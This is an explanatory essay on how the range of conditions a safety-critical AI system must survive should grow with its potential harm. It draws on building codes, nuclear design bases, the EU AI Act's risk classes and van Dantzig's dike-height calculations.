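# How the range of conditions a safety-critical AI system must handle should grow with the harm it could do

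## What an operating range is and why potential harm bears on it

An engineered system stays safe only within some range of conditions. The people who design or regulate it decide how wide that range must be, based partly on how much harm a failure could do. New York City's building code, for example, requires a hospital to withstand stronger winds than a garden shed on the same street. *Structural Design* (2022), a chapter of that code, puts minor storage facilities in Risk Category I, for structures that pose a low hazard to human life if they fail, and hospitals with surgery or emergency care in Category IV. According to the table in American Legal Publishing's *Basic design wind speed*, the shed must withstand gusts of 110 mph and the hospital gusts of 132 mph.

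That table rests on the general claim that the more harm a system could do, the wider the range of conditions in which it must stay safe. For artificial intelligence, this would mean that the maker of a driverless taxi has to plan for rare conditions that the maker of a film recommender can ignore. However, "range" has two meanings, which diverge as the stakes rise, and greater potential harm might call for other measures besides a wider range.

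### The basic terms

Operating conditions are everything about a system's surroundings, inputs, users and own state that can affect whether it behaves safely. The system's own state is easier to forget than weather or road layout. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions blurred cameras, sensor mounts that degrade and start to vibrate, and a software module that uses Celsius while the rest of the machine uses Fahrenheit. Any of these can give a system data unlike its training data.

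Makers of automated vehicles specify the intended operating conditions in an operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from J3016, a standard published by the vehicle engineering body SAE. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, repeats SAE's definition of an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These include weather, geography, time of day and type of road. *OpenODD Concept Paper*, from the car industry standards association ASAM, gives two examples. A slow shuttle's ODD might consist of fixed urban routes shared with pedestrians and cyclists, while a motorway system's ODD might cover four-lane divided roads in dry weather only.

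Nuclear engineers design a plant around its design basis, which the International Atomic Energy Agency defines as the range of conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account, so that the facility can withstand them "without exceeding authorized limits". An event the designers left out is outside the design basis, however likely it was. The Fukushima plant survived the 2011 earthquake, but the tsunami that followed went over its seawall.

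Engineers usually state the rarity of such an event as a return period, the average time between events at least as severe. Its inverse is the yearly probability. The shed's 110 mph gust has a return period of 300 years, so the chance of a stronger one in any year is 1 in 300. The hospital's gust has a return period of 3,000 years. Because these are averages, the gusts don't come at regular intervals. In the New York table, the chance of exceeding the shed's gust within 50 years is 15%, against 1.6% for the hospital's. Over 300 years, the chance of exceeding the shed's gust at least once is 63%.

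A severity class is a grade for how bad the consequences of a failure could be, whatever its likelihood. New York's four risk categories for buildings are severity classes. A building's category depends on its use, and a building with several uses takes the category of the most serious one unless its parts are structurally separate. The severity class of an AI system also depends on context. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), the record of a US National Science Foundation meeting, compares a robot that spills water in a laboratory with the same robot spilling water in the home of someone who needs assistance. It also compares one bad driver with a fleet of vehicles that share a fault in their decision-making software. Range and potential harm are therefore linked, since a company that moves its robot from the laboratory into people's homes widens the range of conditions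 the robot must handle and may also raise its severity class.

### Doing the job and doing no harm

A passenger lift shows the two meanings of "range". The lift carries people while the power is on and the load is below its rated limit. If too many people get in, a buzzer sounds and the doors stay open. If the power fails, a brake holds the car between floors, leaving the passengers stuck but unhurt. The lift's service range is the set of conditions in which it is meant to carry people. Its safe range is the set of conditions in which it must not drop them, which includes the service range as well as overloads, power cuts and a snapped cable.

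US nuclear rules make the same distinction by defining two levels of earthquake. The operating basis earthquake is the shaking through which the equipment needed for continued operation will keep working without undue risk to the public, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that mirrors federal regulations. eCFR, the government's own online edition, defines the safe shutdown earthquake as the shaking through which certain structures, systems and components must still work. If the ground shakes harder than the operating basis earthquake, the operator must shut the plant down, according to CustomsMobile's *Response to seismic events*. The plant then no longer has to produce electricity, but it must still avoid harming anyone.

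As potential harm grows, the service range can shrink while the safe range widens. Suppose a driverless taxi company worries about fatal crashes in fog. It can stop offering rides in fog, which shrinks the service range. It can also require a taxi that meets fog mid-ride to pull over without hitting anyone, which widens the safe range. This fits guidance from the University of York on assuring autonomous systems, under which a vehicle should operate safely within its defined conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. Developers who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the defined conditions may have to restrict them further.

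Restricting a system's operating range reduces safety work only where the operator controls which conditions the system meets. A shuttle on a fixed route never meets a motorway, so nobody has to make it safe there. But fog can arrive ten minutes into a ride even if the company forbids operating in fog, so the shuttle still has to be safe in it.

ODD documents tend to blur the difference between the service range, where a system functions, and the safe range, where it remains safe. The SAE definition concerns where a system functions, while ASAM describes the ODD as the environment in which a vehicle can drive safely. Hodge and colleagues write that nobody can assume the safety guarantees hold once a system is outside its ODD. Taken literally, that makes the safe range no wider than the service range, so a lift's safety guarantee would lapse when the power goes off. An ODD records the service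 range well, but the safe range needs to be stated separately.

### What greater harm can change

Crawford (2023), in an essay on the Roots of Progress blog, points out that "safe" always means acceptably safe rather than perfectly safe. What people accept depends on the size of the potential harm. Safety engineers express this as risk, which *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes as the severity of a hazard combined with its probability. If the severity goes up and people will tolerate no more risk than before, the probability has to come down.

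There are three ways to bring it down. Designers can widen the safe range. Regulators can demand stronger proof that the system really is safe within that range. Or somebody can restrict use, so that the system meets fewer dangerous situations to begin with. A simple formula shows how these relate:

H = N × [u + (1 − u) × q]

H is the expected number of serious failures in a year. N is the number of demanding situations the system meets in that year, u is the share of them that fall outside its safe range, and q is the chance of a serious failure in a situation inside it. As a worst case, the formula assumes that every situation outside the safe range leads to a serious failure. Widening the safe range lowers u, restricting use lowers N, and better design lowers q. Stronger proof lets a careful regulator believe a lower value of q.

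In an invented example, a machine meets 1,000 demanding situations a year. It fails in the 1 in 10,000 that fall outside its safe range and in 1 in 1,000 of the rest, which gives about 1.1 serious failures a year. Widening the range until only a tenth as many situations fall outside it reduces this to about 1.01, which is hardly worth the money. Making the machine ten times more reliable inside its existing range would instead reduce it to about 0.2, and halving its use would reduce it to 0.55.

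A steel frame is usually the opposite case. Engineers know the strength of steel well, so q is small and most of the danger comes from winds beyond the design wind. A wider range therefore makes the frame much safer. Software tends to resemble the invented machine. Khlaaf stresses that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software fails systematically, because of a flaw in its design. Such a flaw can cause failures in ordinary conditions, well inside the range. The claim that more harm calls for a wider range is therefore sound where u dominates, but it is misleading for systems whose main risk is q.

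Restriction is the most familiar of the three in daily life. Crawford's examples are driving and prescription drugs, which are widely available but may require a licence or other permit, unlike most household products. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes something similar for AI, with tiers of access that depend partly on how independently a system acts. Its autonomy scale runs from level 0, where the system only answers prompts, to level 4, where it can acquire resources, start sub-agents or change its own deployment. The two highest levels push a system towards a stricter tier even if its measured capabilities alone would not, on the ground that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single misuse or malfunction. Use in biological design, aviation or the control of critical infrastructure also raises the tier. The proposal has no record of results yet, but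 it shows that potential harm can govern access without setting the width of the safe range.

### Why learned behaviour makes the range harder to know

The limits of an ordinary machine are mostly physical. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) describes a system that works safely within a temperature range. Engineers build the parts for that range, and a simple sensor shows when the air temperature is outside it. A human operator understands the conditions much as the designers did and can step in.

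A machine-learning component learns its behaviour from examples, so besides the physical limits of any machine, it has limits that come from its training data and from how well the training went. These additional limits can't be identified from location or weather. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is clearly outside the written ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD, but the car may not recognise it. The car may also miss a sign because the developers tuned the training for the best overall score and the model never learned that sign. Neither gap is visible in the ODD, and both add to q in the formula, under conditions that are documented as safe.

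Ryan and McDermid go further and argue that the range humans write down differs fundamentally from the range a trained network actually has. They show an image-recognition program labelling street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated test car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost track of her path. The safety driver was distracted, so perception was only part of that failure. In their view, more training data and a tighter ODD would close a few more gaps at best. They would rather probe the trained model to find out where it works. Their short position paper includes no experiment, and they say they are unsure how feasible the probing is. The examples show that the mismatch exists, but not how common it is.

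A better written description is also hard to produce. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating domain, which is what a complete ODD would require. Even for driving, where the ODD has been used most, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls it impossible to enumerate every conceivable situation. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) suggests deriving the range from operating data, which can reveal dependencies between conditions that are hard for an expert to write down. That should help with everyday conditions, but less with the tail, the rare and extreme end of the distribution, where there are few records and where defining the range matters most for a high-harm system.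 The problem is worst for general-purpose language models, which have so many applications that, Khlaaf argues, evaluating their safety is intractable without a defined operating envelope.

### Conditions that happen and conditions someone chooses

Unlike wind and fog, people can react to the design of a building or a car. Khlaaf makes the usual distinction that safety work keeps a system from harming its surroundings, while security work keeps hostile agents in those surroundings from harming the system. Misuse of an AI model fits neither description well, because the hostile person uses the system to harm somebody else.

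The distinction between accident and attack matters here because an attacker can deliberately create a condition that would rarely arise by chance. Suppose that a particular mural makes a driverless taxi brake hard. An artist is very unlikely to happen to paint that mural beside the taxi's route, so the company might reasonably leave it outside the safe range. But someone who knows about the weakness and wants to stop the taxis can paint the mural tomorrow at every junction. The mural's return period does not measure how likely this person is to paint it. If the company fixes the fault, the attacker can look for another picture, so the fix may do less against attack than against accident.

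A designer can ask how rare a chance event the system must survive, but when an adversary chooses the conditions, the designer has to ask how skilled and well funded an adversary the system must survive, and with what access to the system. The nuclear field calls such an adversary the design basis threat, which the IAEA's glossary lists under "threat", separately from earthquakes.

For both kinds of condition, engineers first rate the harm a failure could do, because how rare a condition the system must handle depends on that harm. They then calculate the rarity from the rate of harm that people will accept or, against an adversary, decide how strong an attack the system must withstand. With that settled, they can choose between a wider safe range, stronger proof and tighter restrictions on use. Next, they describe the chosen range precisely enough to check, and prove that the system is safe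 across it. They then have to keep it safe across that range, because roads, users, attackers and the software itself all change after the proof is finished.

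## Rating the harm an AI system could do

The first step is to give the system a severity class. The assessor lists the ways the system could hurt people, whether by failing or through misuse, and traces each one to its worst credible result, assuming that no protective measure works. The system gets the severity class of the worst of these results.

### Listing and tracing

The items on the list are hazards, which Khlaaf defines as conditions that can result in a system harming health, life, assets or the environment. A hazard need not be a malfunction, so a list of malfunctions alone would be incomplete. In her example, an automated car that gets into the correct lane before a turn, as it is required to, can still force a cyclist to swerve. She therefore adds a separate safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at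 a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

Khlaaf makes the list less dependent on imagination by working through categories of operating conditions: the field of application, the people involved, the points where data enters and leaves, the groups most exposed to harm, and assets such as data and computing power. She argues that a general-purpose model needs a separate assessment for each intended use, because the same error can have different causes and consequences in a law firm and in a hospital.

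The next step is to trace each failure or misuse to the harm it could credibly cause. If a driverless taxi's cameras miss a pedestrian, one or two people may die. If its doors jam after a crash and the battery catches fire, everyone inside may die. If somebody sends it into a crowd with a bomb on the back seat, dozens may die. A taxi could also clip a fuel tanker that then rolls into a school, but this isn't a credible harm because it requires too many coincidences. The rating excludes such cases because counting them would put even a bicycle in the top class.

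### Why protections don't count yet

Raters judge a failure by its unmitigated consequence, which is the harm it would do if no protective measure worked. They do this because the rating decides how good the protections have to be. Suppose an AI system sets the dose on a drug pump, and a separate mechanical limiter stops any dose large enough to kill. If the maker counts the limiter when rating the system, the pump looks harmless and gets a low class. Nobody then has to check the limiter very carefully, and a later designer may remove it to save money, even though the low rating was correct only while the limiter was there and working.

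A pump with a limiter is safer than one without, but both get the same class because the maker gets credit for the limiter at the next stage. The class sets the requirements for the pump as a whole, and the limiter can meet most of them. If it does, the limiter needs the strictest checking and the AI software can be checked less strictly.

Learned software gives a further reason to wait before crediting protections. Crediting a protection requires knowing how often it fails. Engineers can measure that for a mechanical part, but Khlaaf calls determining failure probabilities for AI-based systems an open problem. A maker who lowers the class because the model has been trained to refuse dangerous requests is relying on a failure rate that nobody knows.

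The objection is partly right, though. A toy robot whose motor is too weak to break a finger doesn't need a protective measure against breaking fingers, and its rating should reflect that. This kind of physical limit is part of the machine and can't be switched off. If raters ignore such limits, they will fill the top class with harmless products, and people will no longer be able to use it to decide where to spend effort.

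### Choices that change the answer for AI

Raters usually consider a single device. One taxi crash kills at most a few people, say four, so it falls below the top class on a scale where that class starts at ten deaths. If a company runs 10,000 taxis on the same software, the class may change, depending on why the taxis fail.

If brake parts wear out at random and each taxi has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal brake failure in any year, the fleet averages one fatal crash a year. The chance of ten or more in the same year is about 1 in 9 million. If instead the brakes are perfect, but each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a faulty software update makes a tenth of the fleet swerve into oncoming traffic at the same moment, the average is still one crash a year (1/1,000 × 1,000). But in 999 years out of 1,000 nothing happens, and in the other year there are 1,000 crashes and up to 4,000 deaths.

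The two faults have the same H in the formula for expected serious failures because H is an average, but they belong in different severity classes. The brakes can keep the severity class for a single taxi, while the driving software needs the class for the whole fleet.

Software is prone to correlated failures, in which many copies fail at once or for the same reason, because every copy has the same design flaws. Khlaaf cites a case in which a numerical error in the code caused uncontrolled acceleration. A harm rating should therefore cover everything that runs the same software, which may include a rival company's taxis if their vision model came from the same supplier.

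Some shared faults do their damage slowly. If every taxi has trouble recognising wheelchairs, the crashes will be spread over months, and the company can ground the fleet after the first crash, which it would have no time to do with the faulty update. But grounding is a protective measure, so the rating has to allow for a company that doesn't notice the pattern or act on it.

An AI system that only gives advice causes harm through the people who rely on it. Khlaaf's example is a language model whose biased text favours some groups over others. She grades the severity as "critical", in a category that includes incitement and discrimination leading to physical or mental injuries to multiple people. Makers often answer that a human checks the output. This check is another protective measure, and the human's role in it is often vague. Khlaaf lists nine possible roles for this person, including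 correcting errors, taking the blame and being a "warm body", and argues that leaving the role unspecified obscures the risk. A nurse who has checked 200 correct doses may not check the next one carefully. The rating should therefore assume that people act on the output as they would if it were usually right.

Raters must also decide whose behaviour to include. European law uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, a copy of the law with its definitions inserted, defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". A driver who naps while a motorway assistant steers is a clear example. The wording is not limited to well-meaning users, and it also covers other AI systems that feed the first one strange inputs. A rating that considers only intended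 use would leave out both careless misuse, such as the nap, and malicious misuse, such as bomb-making.

### How the EU AI Act sorts systems

The EU's AI Act turns this kind of rating into law. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser et al., 2025) describes the Act's four risk levels. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and places strict obligations on high-risk systems. Most other systems, including spam filters and recommenders, fall into the two lower levels and have few duties or none.

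Article 6 provides two routes into the high-risk class. The first is through Annex I, a list of EU product laws. A system takes this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second is through Annex III, a list of uses. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues give its eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

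*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, states that the old definition of "safety component" risked overrating systems by extending the high-risk class beyond what the risk justified. Under the new text, a system used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception is close to the principle of unmitigated consequence, because it depends on what a failure would do rather than on how the system is labelled.

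The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties, originally due to start applying in August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Route | Examples | Do Articles 9 to 15 apply directly? | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III | Exam scoring, CV sorting, critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, Section A | Medical devices | Yes, less any overlap with equivalent product rules | 2 August 2028 |
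| Annex I, Section B | Cars, aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery | No, sector laws are to adopt matching requirements | 2 August 2028 for machinery |

The driverless taxi is in the last row, so the EU AI Act leaves most of the taxi's safety requirements to vehicle regulation.

For the systems it covers directly, the AI Act sets out the main duties in Article 9. Under the amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use and evaluate those that may emerge under foreseeable misuse. They must then reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for the risks that remain, and give deployers, the organisations that use the system, the information that Article 13 requires. The remaining risk must be judged acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Before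 the system goes on sale, the provider must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance.

Providers must evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but one clause ties the protective measures only to risks from intended use. A later paragraph mostly closes this gap by requiring providers to reduce all the risks they have evaluated. *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports the wider reading by mentioning mitigation in light of foreseeable misuse. It also mentions risks from the interaction between a system and its environment, which is the closest these provisions come to a range of operating conditions.

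Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*. Providers must declare the accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

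Article 9's requirements don't rise with severity on any fixed scale. They are the same for all high-risk systems, so software that ranks job applicants and software that helps run a power grid fall under the same rules. Severity affects what a provider must do only through judgement. The law's definition of risk combines probability and severity, as Khlaaf's does, so an "acceptable" risk should mean a lower probability where the harm is worse. Test thresholds must also suit the intended purpose. A conscientious provider could use these provisions to develop something like New York's table for wind, but the law doesn't require it.

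The amended Act explicitly scales some duties by company size. Small and medium-sized firms may file simplified documentation, although the required level of protection stays the same. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness, and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for calibrating the key requirements. A new standard, EN 18228, might also help, since it converts the Act's requirements into a structured process for assessing and controlling risks, according to VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026). Without some kind of grading, designers can learn from the high-risk label that a system needs a safe range, but little about how wide that range should be.

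### How ratings go wrong

Classification under Article 6 starts from the intended purpose "as specified by the provider", according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. This is reasonable for accidents, because the purpose largely determines where a system runs and what depends on it, but it works badly for misuse. Suppose a company sells a chemistry tutor built on a powerful language model. The tutor's purpose is harmless, but someone who wants to make a poison will care only about what the model can do.

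Khlaaf would still start from how the system is used. She compares the problem to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle, and she thinks it's unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general model for every conceivable task. Her argument is persuasive for accidents, because their consequences depend on the setting, but it doesn't help with the poisoner, who chooses the task himself. It is safer to rate a general-purpose system by both its use and its capabilities, and take the higher class.

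EU law already bases some rules on what AI systems can do. It presumes that general-purpose models above a certain threshold have "high impact capabilities" and classifies them as posing systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). AI laboratories also set their own capability thresholds. From 2 December 2026, the EU's 2026 amendments will also ban systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Even if the provider declares another purpose, the ban applies when the system's capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and it lacks adequate safeguards. A ban can take safeguards into account because it applies to a finished product, but a rating should consider the harm possible without them because it determines which safeguards the product needs.

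A provider can also try to lower a rating by splitting a system into modules that look harmless separately. The Commission's draft guidelines would not allow this. Under the interpretation in the law firm Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act*, several AI agents working together must be assessed from end to end. That requirement addresses different parts joined into one system, but not thousands of identical copies that share a fault.

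Other ratings are correct at first but become wrong when people use the system differently. A hospital might buy an assistant to book appointments, and staff might then start using it to decide which patients can wait. The code is the same, but an error could now kill a patient. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires regular review throughout a system's life, but only for systems already classed as high-risk. The booking assistant never was, so this requirement wouldn't prompt anyone to reassess it.

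If another company turns such a system into a high-risk one, that company takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then share its documentation and the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless it clearly specified at the outset that the system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. In that case, the new provider may have to rate the system without knowing how it tends to fail.

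The number of copies of a system can also grow without a new rating. Under the European Union's transitional rules, a maker that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply can keep selling identical units without meeting those duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A firm that sells one AI-controlled medical device to a private clinic in July 2028 could sell thousands more in 2029. The later devices would still have to comply with medical device law but not with the AI Act's high-risk duties, even though a fault could by then hurt patients in thousands of clinics instead of one.

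## Calculating how rare a condition the system must still survive

A severity class shows how bad a failure could be, but not how wide the safe range must be. To work out the range from the class, engineers need a tolerable rate, the highest frequency of a given harm that a rule allows or an operator accepts. From that rate they can calculate how rare a condition must be before the system is allowed to fail in it.

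### From a tolerable rate to a return period

A system can do serious harm because it meets a condition beyond its safe range or because of a fault inside that range. Both count towards the same limit:

L × c + W ≤ T

L is the number of times a year that the system meets a condition beyond its safe range, which is N × u in the earlier formula. The chance that such a condition then causes serious harm is c, which the earlier formula set at 1 as a worst case. W is the yearly rate of serious harm inside the range, and T is the tolerable rate. The return period of conditions beyond the range is 1/L, so the range must be wide enough that

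1/L ≥ c / (T − W)

Suppose a regulator tolerates one fatal accident in 10,000 years from a machine that could kill one person. Suppose also that faults inside the range kill someone once in 50,000 years on average, and that half of the conditions beyond the range would be fatal. The machine then has to survive every condition with a return period of up to 6,250 years.

An accident with a larger version of the machine would kill ten people. If the regulator wants no more deaths per year than before, the tolerable accident rate must be inversely proportional to severity, so it drops to one in 100,000 years. Faults inside the range alone would cause accidents more often than that, so widening the range cannot meet the target. If the maker also cuts those faults to a tenth of their current rate, the required return period is 62,500 years. Ten times the harm therefore requires a return period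 ten times longer, provided the machine also becomes ten times more reliable inside its range.

A return period ten times longer requires a wider range of conditions, though not necessarily in proportion. How much wider depends on how quickly conditions become rarer as they get worse, which Dutch mathematicians had to estimate for the sea.

### How high to build a dike

On 1 February 1953 a storm flood in the south-west of the Netherlands broke the dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. According to *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956), until a few decades earlier engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record at each place. A government committee appointed in 1940 concluded that floods have no practical upper limit, so the sea could overtop a dike of any height. After the 1953 flood, the government's new Delta Commission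 asked van Dantzig, a mathematician, how high the dikes should be. He looked for the height that minimises building costs plus expected flood losses.

TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a page in a university textbook, gives a simple version of his calculation. The chance that the sea rises above height h in a given year is roughly

P = e^(−(h − A)/B)

Statisticians fit the constants A and B to tide records. A sets the starting level, and B determines how quickly higher levels become rare. For every B metres of extra height, the chance falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

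The calculation assumes that the land floods whenever the sea is higher than the dike, and that a flood destroys everything on it, at a cost of D. The expected yearly loss is then P × D. To add up the losses of all future years, van Dantzig divided P × D by r′, the interest rate minus the rate at which wealth grows. With r′ at 0.015, a loss of one guilder every year forever counts as about 67 guilders today.

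Raising a dike from its old height h₀ costs a fixed sum I₀ plus an amount I for each metre. The total cost is therefore

I₀ + I × (h − h₀) + P × D / r′

A higher dike costs more to build but reduces the expected loss. The total is lowest at the height where another centimetre costs exactly as much as it saves. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

I − P × D / (B × r′) = 0

and therefore

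P = I × B × r′ / D

h = A − B × ln P

For South Holland, the Delta Commission put the damage D at 24.2 billion guilders and the cost I at 40.1 million guilders per metre. It used 0.33 m for B, 0.015 for r′ and 1.96 m for A. These figures give a best flood probability of about 8 in a million per year (a return period of 125,000 years) and a best height of 5.83 m.

With a dike of 5.83 m, the expected loss from all future floods has a present value of about 13.2 million guilders. One more centimetre would reduce that by 3%, or about 400,000 guilders, which is about what it would cost to build. Raising the dike from 3.25 m to 5.83 m was much more clearly worthwhile. By the same formula, the old dike had a 1 in 50 chance of flooding each year, which makes the expected loss about 32 billion guilders. The raising cost about 213 million.

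If the damage were ten times greater, the best flood probability would be ten times lower, with a return period of about 1.25 million years. The dike would need only B × ln 10, or 0.76 m, of extra height, which would cost about 30 million guilders. The expected future loss would still be 13.2 million guilders, because at the best height it equals I × B, whatever the damage. Setting the tolerable rate in inverse proportion to severity, a regulator's rule of thumb, is therefore also the cheapest choice here.

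The Dutch government chose a less strict standard based on water levels with a return period of 10,000 years, which corresponds to a height of 5.00 m under the same formula. According to Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, one reason was the Delta Commission's guess that floods would be 12.5 times rarer than water levels above the design height, which later studies contradicted. In his final report of 1960, van Dantzig expressed great disappointment at the legal height.

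### When the potential harm keeps growing

Eijgenraam, an economist at the Dutch government's planning bureau CPB, calls van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong". Because the land was sinking relative to the sea, van Dantzig wanted the authorities to raise the dikes again at regular intervals, each time restoring the same flood probability. But the wealth behind the dikes also grows, so with the same probability the expected loss is larger after each raising. Van Dantzig allowed for this growth only when he calculated the first raising.

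In Eijgenraam's solution, the expected yearly loss moves between two fixed limits, and the flood probability falls as the country gets richer. The authorities wait until the loss reaches the upper limit, where the first year's savings from a higher dike would cover a year's interest on its cost. They then raise the dike enough to bring the loss down to the lower limit, and wait again.

Eijgenraam reworked van Dantzig's figures for Central Holland this way. Van Dantzig's method would have added 75 cm to the dikes every 75 years, just enough to make up for an expected relative rise in sea level of 1 cm a year. Eijgenraam's adds 129 cm every 73 years. The extra 56 cm compensates for wealth growing by 2% a year, and it makes floods about four times rarer after each round than after the one before. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* describes a later refinement of van Dantzig's model and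 applies it to every Dutch dike ring, an area enclosed by dikes and high ground. The government accepted the resulting standards in its Delta Programme of 2015.

An AI system's potential harm can grow much faster than a country's wealth. The Next Web (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had about 2,000 vehicles in September 2025 and 3,791 roughly eight months later. If a regulator had set a fixed limit on the company's total serious crashes, the permitted rate per car would have fallen by almost half in that time, whereas a dike authority has decades to make such a correction.

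### Should large accidents count for more?

So far, an accident that kills ten people has counted as exactly ten times as bad as an accident that kills one. Some regulators and economists think it should count for more. A simple way to do this is to raise the severity S to a power m:

T = K / S^m

The constant K sets the overall strictness. Ten times the harm makes the tolerable rate ten times lower if m is 1, and a hundred times lower if m is 2. TU Delft mentions a 1997 extension of van Dantzig's model that squares the damage, as when m is 2. In South Holland, ten times the damage would then add 1.52 metres to the dike instead of 0.76 metres.

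The choice of m matters more for the taxi company with 10,000 cars. Its brake failures kill four people a year on average, and its faulty update kills 4,000 once in 1,000 years, which also averages four a year. When m is 2, the brakes score 16 a year (4²) and the update scores 16,000 (4,000² / 1,000), so the company would have to make the update fault a thousand times rarer for the scores to match.

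Van Dantzig gave two reasons for weighting large losses more. First, harm grows faster than the flooded area, because a country that loses more land has fewer resources left to move people and cattle, feed them and reclaim the land. Beyond some unknown point, the country could not recover. Second, people would rather spend a million guilders on a dike than lose a million in a flood, because a flood also brings disease, disorganisation and shock, perhaps in the middle of a war. He also doubted whether an average is a good guide when a society faces too few comparable risks for the losses to even out.

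One argument against giving extra weight to deaths in large accidents is that a death in a small accident is just as bad for the victim and the family. A safety authority that applies this extra weight to a fixed budget will sometimes pay to prevent one disaster when the same money would have saved more people from ordinary crashes. Eijgenraam also observes that a government has very diversified investments, so most of its risks cancel out or cost no more than a normal insurance premium. He makes an exception for risks that rise and fall with the whole economy. His model allows an extra weight for large floods, but his calculations don't use one.

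Double counting is another reason for caution. If a large flood costs more per hectare because nobody is left to help, that extra cost belongs in D, and an authority that then squares D counts it twice. It seems better to estimate such knock-on losses directly as far as possible, and keep the extra weight for accidents from which a society might not recover. Eijgenraam's argument about diversification is weakest for those accidents, since a loss on that scale would damage all the other investments too.

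TU Delft's *Economic Optimization* assumes that all damage has a price in money, but lives are hard to price. Van Dantzig found that any price per life he considered acceptable would raise the dikes by a barely perceptible amount, and he thought it made no sense to add a centimetre on account of human lives. In his own calculation he doubled the damage to cover lives and other losses that are hard to price. This factor of two raises every dike by the same amount, about 23 cm with the South Holland figures, and doesn't change how quickly the range of conditions grows with the harm. Van Dantzig wrote that the responsible authorities should choose the factor, since mathematics, statistics and economics can't determine it.

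### How the tail sets the width of the range

The dike needed so little extra height because water levels become rarer quickly as they rise. Their distribution has an exponential tail, so designing for an event ten times rarer always adds the same amount to the range. For other kinds of condition, the same tenfold change can extend the range enormously or hardly at all.

In a power-law tail, the chance of exceeding a level x is proportional to 1/x^a, where a is a constant. To design for an event ten times rarer, engineers have to multiply the level by 10^(1/a). That is a factor of 10 if a is 1, about 3.2 if a is 2, and about 1.8 if a is 4. Some conditions have an upper bound instead. If the water in a canal spills over the far bank at a certain level, it can hardly rise further, so a dike slightly above that level is high enough for any return period.

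The table compares the heights a dike would need if the once-in-10,000-years water level were 5 m in each case. The power law uses a = 2. The bounded tail ends at 5.05 m, and the chance of the water exceeding a given level in that tail is proportional to how far the level is below 5.05 m.

| Tail | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 10 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 5.00 m | 5.045 m | 5.05 m |
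| Exponential, as in South Holland | 5.00 m | 5.76 m | 7.28 m |
| Power law | 5.00 m | 15.8 m | 158 m |

A power-law tail also changes the answer to van Dantzig's cost problem. If each metre still cost the same, ten times the damage would justify a dike about 2.2 times as high, which would make floods only 4.6 times rarer. The cheapest solution would therefore let the expected loss rise with the damage. A regulator who wants to keep the expected loss constant has to demand a higher, more expensive dike than the cost calculation supports.

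The calculation can be even harder when harm increases as conditions get worse. Eijgenraam shows that when deeper water does more damage, the expected loss stays finite only if the damage grows more slowly than the probability falls. Exponential tails usually fall fast enough, but heavy tails may not, and the calculation then gives no answer unless something caps the damage, such as the total wealth behind the dike or the number of cars in a fleet.

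### Which tail AI systems face

There is some evidence that driving behaviour has heavy tails. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that a shifted power law, which is a power law with a constant added so that it also fits everyday values, fit detailed trajectories from human-driven and automated vehicles well. The average R² was about 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. Models based on the bell curve, whose tail thins out even faster than an exponential one, fit much worse. They are a poor basis for a safe range because they underestimate how often rare, dangerous behaviour occurs.

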